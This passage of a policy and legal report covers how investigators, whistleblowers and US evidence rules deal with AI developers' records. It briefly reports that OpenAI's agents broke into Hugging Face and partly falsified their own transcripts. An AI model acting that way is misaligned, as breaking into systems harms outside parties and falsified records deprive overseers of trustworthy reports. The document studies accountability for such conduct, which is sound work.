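| Auditor or verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Yearly, or at least every six months | Legal right of access, with daily penalties for refusal |
| Researchers under METR's plan | After a serious incident | By agreement |
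| Board modelled on the NTSB | After a serious incident | Subpoena |
| State attorney general today | After suspecting a breach of the law | Subpoena |

A developer can also resist a subpoena. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI states no penalty for refusing, so the state might have to ask a court to enforce it. The subpoena rests on Alabama's consumer protection law, but none of its 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers, which gives OpenAI an obvious ground to contest its scope. A national investigation board with a specific mandate would avoid that dispute over scope.

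### What staff know

Wirecard's auditors did not uncover the fraud. Pav Gill, a lawyer in its Singapore office, collected internal documents that reached the *Financial Times*, which began publishing articles on them in 2019. The German financial regulator at first filed a criminal complaint against the journalists.

An employee can tell an investigator that a record ought to exist, which a hash cannot do. An engineer who remembered all 40 runs of the payment test could have revealed that six were missing. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their verification methods because these could still work if the technical methods failed. A developer that defeated a chip's security features would still have to rely on everyone who knew about the deception to stay silent.

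The chance that someone reports a concealed training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87% for 100 people but only 18% for ten. The 2% is only an illustration, and real employees do not decide independently, since a single dismissal can frighten all of them. But whistleblowing should still work better against a large secret project than against six deleted test runs that perhaps two people noticed.

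Interviews make up for some of this, because the investigator does not have to wait for a volunteer. Questioning several people separately can also reveal contradictions. But witnesses forget, may know only their own part of a project, and may own shares that would lose value if the truth came out. A disgruntled employee may exaggerate. Testimony is most useful when it gives the investigator something to check, such as the name of a missing file or the date of a test.

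### Legal protection for staff

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

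These protections have gaps. SB 53's special protection does not cover an engineer on an ordinary product team, and a badly isolated test may not threaten enough harm to count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Another California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but dangerous testing may be legal. The EU's rule is wider because its AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, to reports of breaches of the Act.

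Private contracts can silence people too. In 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for exit agreements under which former staff who disparaged the company could lose shares they had already earned. It then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

Federal whistleblower protection specific to AI remains a proposal. Section 113 of a June 2026 draft bill would have banned AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who lawfully report problems, according to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this ban among the draft's main provisions on advanced models. The FRONTIER Act followed a month later from the same two sponsors, but the summary from Trahan's office lists no such section. The Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.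 That list doesn't include whistleblower protection, so California's whistleblower rules might survive, but a developer could argue that they are part of the same statute the Act was meant to displace.

### Alabama's request for names

In the eighth request of its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about testing any of its models. The request has no date limit and is not restricted to the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Less than three weeks earlier, the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI had asked it to ensure that no staff suffered "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing. The Next Web sees the two demands as complementary, because Alabama would learn who the witnesses are and the attorneys general have warned OpenAI not to punish them.

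Alabama has good reason to ask for the names of people who raised concerns. Someone may have raised a concern in a meeting where nobody took minutes, and a request for documents would not find it. If Alabama knows who spoke up, it can interview them and notice if they later lose their jobs. OpenAI presumably already knows who most of them are, since they raised their concerns inside the company.

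But the request would also make OpenAI compile scattered conversations into a list of its internal critics. Some may have spoken in confidence to one manager, and others may have asked a routine question about a test and have no wish to become witnesses. The states' warning covers only *protected* whistleblowing, and an engineer who complained in a chat message may not meet the legal definition. If staff expect that expressing any doubt will put them on a state's list, they may keep later doubts to themselves, which would leave future investigators with less evidence.

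Alabama could reduce these risks and still reach the witnesses. OpenAI's outside lawyers could compile the list and keep it from managers. The state could invite staff to contact it directly and privately. It could also interview everyone who worked on a particular test, so that an interview would not single anyone out as a critic. These steps would take longer than sending one request, and OpenAI's lawyers are not neutral. But the states' demand for protection is easier to meet if fewer people at OpenAI know who has spoken to investigators.

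### Access by invitation

The main argument for voluntary access is speed. METR commented on OpenAI's experiments before the company released gpt-oss-120b, when better tests could still affect the decision. A subpoena would have come too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had outside researchers in its offices within about ten days of realising what its agents had done, three weeks before Alabama issued its subpoena. Redwood Research, which took part, calls the data and conversations OpenAI provided "an excellent precedent". Engineers may also speak more freely to researchers than to a prosecutor, and a company that fears a lawsuit may let its lawyers answer every question.

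The drawback of voluntary reviews is that a developer can withdraw an invitation, narrow it or never send one. The developers most in need of examination have the least reason to volunteer, so successful voluntary reviews may be poor evidence about the rest of the industry. METR has acknowledged that concern about future invitations affected some of its drafting in August. Disclosing such pressure does not remove it, because the developer still decides whom to invite back.

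A legal right of access would help even if examiners rarely used it. A developer would gain less by refusing to share transcripts voluntarily if it knew an investigator could demand them, and METR could have asked for a broader scope with less fear of losing the access it already had. The law would need to allow for early, informal reviews, perhaps by letting a developer count them towards its yearly audit if the examiner had met the audit's conditions on access and publication. METR's 2025 review would not have met those conditions, because OpenAI could withhold its approval of the text.

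## How courts treat records kept by an interested party

If a dispute over an AI model reaches trial, a judge or jury has to decide how to treat the developer's records. Courts have long experience with this, because most companies that are sued wrote and kept much of the evidence themselves. Judges treat three questions separately: whether a party may use a record at all, how much to believe it, and what follows if it is missing.

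In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a party may use a record, and the jury, if there is one, decides how much weight it deserves. A rule of civil procedure sets out what the court may do when a party has lost electronic records. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply only in federal courts. They don't apply to California's suit against OpenAI, which is in a state court that follows California's own rules, but they would apply to a similar claim brought in federal court.

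### Proving that a file is genuine

Under Rule 901, a party that offers a record must authenticate it by producing "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the record is what the party claims. This threshold is low, because the judge need not be convinced as long as a reasonable jury could be. The rule's examples of sufficient evidence include the record's distinctive contents, testimony from someone who knows the record, or a description of the system that made it, with evidence that the system produces accurate results.

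Since December 2017, a party has often been able to authenticate electronic records without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a record that an electronic system generated. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, with the copy usually verified by a hash. Law Journal Newsletters (2018) gives the example of a company whose expert copies a desktop computer before examining it. The expert once had to testify that the copy was accurate, but can now certify in writing that the hashes of the copy and the original match. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

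Matching hashes in such a certificate show only that the copy is the same as the file on the developer's disk on the day of copying, and someone could have edited that file the day before. For records made by a system, according to the official commentary published by U.S. Courts, certifying a spreadsheet "establishes only that the output came from the computer". The opponent may still object that the information is unreliable. Some of the confusion between authenticity and reliability comes from Rule 901 itself. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's example about accurate systems mixes up the two. A court that accepts a developer's log as authentic has decided where the log came from, but not whether it is complete or true.

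Because the threshold is low, a developer also does not need a tamper-evident log to get its records into court, and an opponent gains little by arguing that someone *could* have altered them. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case.

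### Why a record is easier to use against its maker

Authentication is often easy. The larger obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which excludes most out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true, mainly because nobody can cross-examine a document. If an engineer writes in an incident report that an agent never touched customer data, and the developer offers the report to prove it, the report is hearsay and is admissible only under an exception.

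The exception that companies use most is for business records, in Rule 803(6). It has five conditions:

1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
2. The company kept it in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such a record was a regular practice.
4. A qualified witness shows all this, in person or by certificate.
5. The opponent does not show that the source, or the way someone prepared the record, indicates "a lack of trustworthiness".

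*§ 33.10 BUSINESS RECORDS*, a legal text, quotes the reasons the rule's drafters gave for trusting business records: systematic checking, habits of precision, the business's own reliance on the records, and employees' duty to be accurate. These reasons apply well to a training log, which engineers need when they restart a run after a crash, but less well to an incident report the company writes knowing that regulators will read it.

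Records prepared for a legal dispute are even weaker. In *United States v. Casoni* (1992), the Third Circuit held that the trial judge should not have admitted one man's notes and proffer (an outline of the evidence a witness could give) as business records, because the proffer was not trustworthy enough and he had prepared the notes with litigation in mind. A developer could expect the same objection if it offered its own account of an incident, written after a regulator's first letter.

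Which side has to prove whether a record is trustworthy matters a great deal when one side holds the evidence. The developer first has to show that it made and kept the record in the ordinary way. The opponent then has to show what is wrong with the record, but most of the evidence for that may be on the developer's servers. Outside evidence, such as a cloud bill or a victim's server log, can therefore affect both whether the jury sees the record and whether they believe it.

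The business-record conditions do not apply when the opponent offers the developer's record. Under Rule 801(d)(2), an employee's statement is not hearsay when a party offers it against the employer, provided the statement concerned the employee's work and was made while the employee still worked there. Teaching notes from Indiana University give the example of a landlord's record of damage. A tenant can use the record against the landlord without meeting any of the business-record conditions, but the landlord must meet them all to use it against the tenant.

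If an engineer writes in a casual chat message that a model is not safe to release, an injured customer can use the message against the developer, but the developer could not use a similar message saying "looks safe to me" to prove that the model was safe. This rule is fair in principle, since a company can call its own engineers to explain what they wrote. But it also gives a cautious company a reason to discourage staff from putting doubts in writing. The rule does not cover what former employees say after they leave, so a claimant who wants their account will usually need them to testify.

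This asymmetry is weaker for the records that matter most in an AI case. The rules define a "statement" as something a *person* asserts. On that wording, an entry that a program writes automatically is not hearsay, whichever side offers it, and neither is an AI agent's description of its own actions. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) says the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output generally, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. On this reading, a developer could offer its agents' transcripts in its own defence after authenticating them, without meeting the five conditions. The opponent would have to attack their reliability instead.

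| Record | Offered by the developer | Offered against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's chat message about a risk | Hearsay, and probably too informal to be a business record | Usable, if it concerned the engineer's work |
| Incident report written after a regulator's letter | Hearsay, and open to attack as untrustworthy | Usable |
| Automatic log or agent transcript | Probably not hearsay, but needs authentication | The same |
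| Outside examiner's report | Hearsay, so the examiner would normally testify | The same, unless the developer has adopted the report as its own |

### Summaries and outside reports

Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the contents of records too long to examine conveniently in court, such as the transcripts METR received. The party must let the other side examine the originals or copies. A developer therefore could not use a table of scores to prove what its transcripts contain while withholding the transcripts from the other side.

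Rule 1004 lets the developer's opponent prove the contents of an original in another way if the developer controls the original, knows that its contents will be in dispute and does not produce it. For instance, someone who had read a transcript could describe it. The rule also allows other evidence when all the originals have been lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed them in bad faith.

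In a civil case, the hearsay rule does not exclude a public office's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. METR is a private organisation, so its report on OpenAI's agents would not qualify for this exception. Its researchers could testify as experts instead, but the party calling them would have to show that their opinions were more likely than not based on sufficient data and reliable methods. The opposing party would probably cross-examine them about the gaps in the transcripts that METR disclosed.

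A federal judge can also appoint an expert. Under Rule 706, the court defines the expert's duties, sets the pay and, in most civil cases, decides how the parties share the cost. Either side may question the expert. Court appointment addresses two of the weaknesses of a voluntary review, because the developer controls neither the scope nor the fee. The expert would still depend on the parties and the court's orders for access to records.

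### Evidence that an AI produced

If an expert witness relies on an AI's analysis of transcripts, as METR did, the judge will test that reliance under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. Furman explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party instead offers the output through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works.

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony if the evidence would count as expert opinion coming from a person. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union replied that courts were already seeing the problem, especially in criminal cases. Others thought it was too early for a rule. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, pointed out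 that, taken literally, it covers any computer printout.

The revised draft of May 2026 refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft commentary suggests that judges ask:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case;
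- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it.

These are good questions to ask about an AI that reads a suspect developer's transcripts, particularly if that developer also built the AI. The draft would probably not cover a plain log of an agent's actions, because a person describing those actions would be giving facts rather than an expert opinion.

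Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to recommend it for now, and its supervising body agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October 2026 on whether new AI rules were needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

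The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on fabricated evidence, Rule 901(c), but has little evidence so far that courts need it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Under the draft, a party that alleges fabrication by generative AI would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it occurred. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

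Most discussion of the draft concerns video and audio, but its definition includes text, so it might apply to the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, some of which the agents had partly falsified. Today, a certificate from an OpenAI engineer would probably be enough to authenticate them. Under the draft, a party could cite METR's findings to demand stronger proof for the affected transcripts, but could not challenge the rest just because an AI had written them too.

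### When a record is missing

Federal courts deal with lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, sets out the conditions. A court can act only if:

1. the party should have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one;
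2. the information is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it;
3. nobody can restore or replace it from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The judge may go further only after finding that the party that lost the records intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge can then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party. Lawyers call the presumption an adverse inference.

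The duty to preserve records usually begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a vague complaint may not be enough. The party must then suspend routine deletion, as a court held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. A separate legal duty to keep records, such as a retention rule for AI logs, does not by itself create a duty to preserve them for an opponent in a lawsuit. A claimant could therefore have no remedy under Rule 37(e) even if the developer broke a regulator's retention rule.

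By this test, OpenAI probably did nothing wrong when it erased the agents' first message board on 6 July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun, and an outage and a security investigation would not normally lead a company to expect a lawsuit. Deleting the same messages after 20 July would have been much harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company.

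Judges have several ways to repair the harm from lost evidence without finding bad intent. In *Ericksen v. Kaplan Higher Education*, the court barred a party from using an email at trial because the party had failed to preserve data that might have shown the email was not authentic. In *Cahill v. Dart*, the court barred a party from testifying about what someone had seen on a missing section of video. Similar orders could stop a developer from quoting the favourable part of a test after losing the rest.

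Intent is much harder to prove. One appeals court held that even gross negligence is not enough, and another court found no bad faith where a company had deleted documents under a routine policy. But judges can infer intent from circumstances. In a case over a railway accident, the defendants went more than four years without checking whether files from an event data recorder had uploaded properly. The court called this "unfathomable" and found it sufficient evidence of intent. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, after a senior executive deleted a large amount of email, the court imposed a $3 million punitive sanction and made the company pay its opponent's legal fees.

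The demanding standard has a reasonable purpose. According to the official commentary reproduced by e-Discovery Team, federal courts had applied different standards, and companies were spending too much on preserving data because they feared severe sanctions. An AI developer that had to keep every transcript in case of a lawsuit would face the same problem, and the requirement would also affect its users, whose conversations it would be storing. The drawback is that the evidence of a developer's intentions is mainly in its own messages, which may also be missing.

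Judges may also let jurors hear about lost evidence without telling them to presume anything. *Amended Rule 37(e)* calls this a slippery slope, because jurors who hear that a company lost evidence may punish it whatever the judge says. In an antitrust case against the airlines Delta and AirTran, the court excluded such evidence because it feared the trial would become about how the parties had handled documents. But in a case about an AI incident, the completeness of the developer's log may be one of the main issues, and the jury could hardly decide it without hearing about the gaps.

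According to the official commentary, the rule prevents federal judges from using state law or their general powers to decide when these measures apply, but does not affect any separate right to sue for spoliation that a state may recognise. By 2017, courts had ignored the amended rule in more than 60 decisions, often without explanation, so its effects were less predictable than its text suggests.

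### A hash-chained log in the developer's defence

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and in 2028 the agent makes a forged transfer. The wholesaler sues the developer in federal court. The developer replies that it tested the agent carefully and offers the log of a payment test from March 2027. The log contains 34 runs, and the agent refused in every one. The entries form a hash chain, and an outside timestamping service has held the final link since the night of the test. But the wholesaler has obtained the cloud company's bill, which lists 40 runs.

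**May the developer use the log?** The developer should need only one certificate to authenticate the log. An engineer can confirm that the copy matches the original, and the link held by the timestamping service shows that the original has not changed since March 2027. Most companies cannot prove that much about their records. A program wrote the entries automatically, so the hearsay rule probably does not exclude them.

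One column needs more proof because its entries are a person's assertions. After each run, an employee read the transcript and marked it "refused", so the developer has to show that staff made these marks promptly and as a regular practice. The developer may also want to argue that no forged transfer occurred because the log contains none. Rule 803(7) allows this argument for records that a company regularly keeps, unless the opponent shows signs that they are untrustworthy. The wholesaler would point to the six extra runs on the bill as such a sign. The judge could exclude both the marks and the argument, or admit them and let the jury consider the bill.

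If the wholesaler found a spreadsheet made by one of the developer's employees that listed all 40 runs, including six failures, the wholesaler could use it against the developer without showing that anyone kept it regularly or carefully.

How much weight the log deserves depends on whether it is complete, which the jury would have to decide first and the hash chain can't show. If the 34 runs were the whole test, they would be good evidence, because an agent that refuses only 85% of the time would refuse 34 times in a row about once in 250 tests (0.85^34 ≈ 0.4%). The developer could call the engineer who ran the test, who might explain that six runs stopped before the agent started. The wholesaler could cross-examine that engineer and ask for the error messages.

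If the six transcripts are missing, the consequences depend on when and why they disappeared. Suppose the developer deleted them in June 2027 under its usual 90-day schedule, but the wholesaler had written in May threatening to sue over an earlier faulty payment. The table compares that case with some alternatives.

| What happened to the six transcripts | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
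| The test program never saved them | No measures, because the developer did not lose a record it once had |
| Routine deletion in June, with no threat of a lawsuit | No measures, because there was no duty to preserve them yet |
| Routine deletion in June, after the threat in May | Measures to repair the harm, such as barring the developer from relying on the other 34 |
| The same, but the cloud company still has copies | No measures for the loss; the wholesaler gets the copies |
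| A manager deleted them to keep them from the wholesaler | An adverse inference, or judgment against the developer |

In the first two cases, the wholesaler could still argue to the jury that the log is incomplete.

Suppose instead that the developer had put all 40 runs in the chain before losing six. The surviving 34 would no longer reproduce the link held by the timestamping service. The wholesaler could then prove, without the cloud bill or a witness, that the log had once contained something else, although the chain could not show what was in the missing runs.

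Rule 37(e) does not penalize failing to create a record, so a lawyer worried about future claims might advise a developer to log only what the law requires. A developer that followed this advice would have no lost transcripts to explain, but it would have to defend its testing with little more than its engineers' memories.
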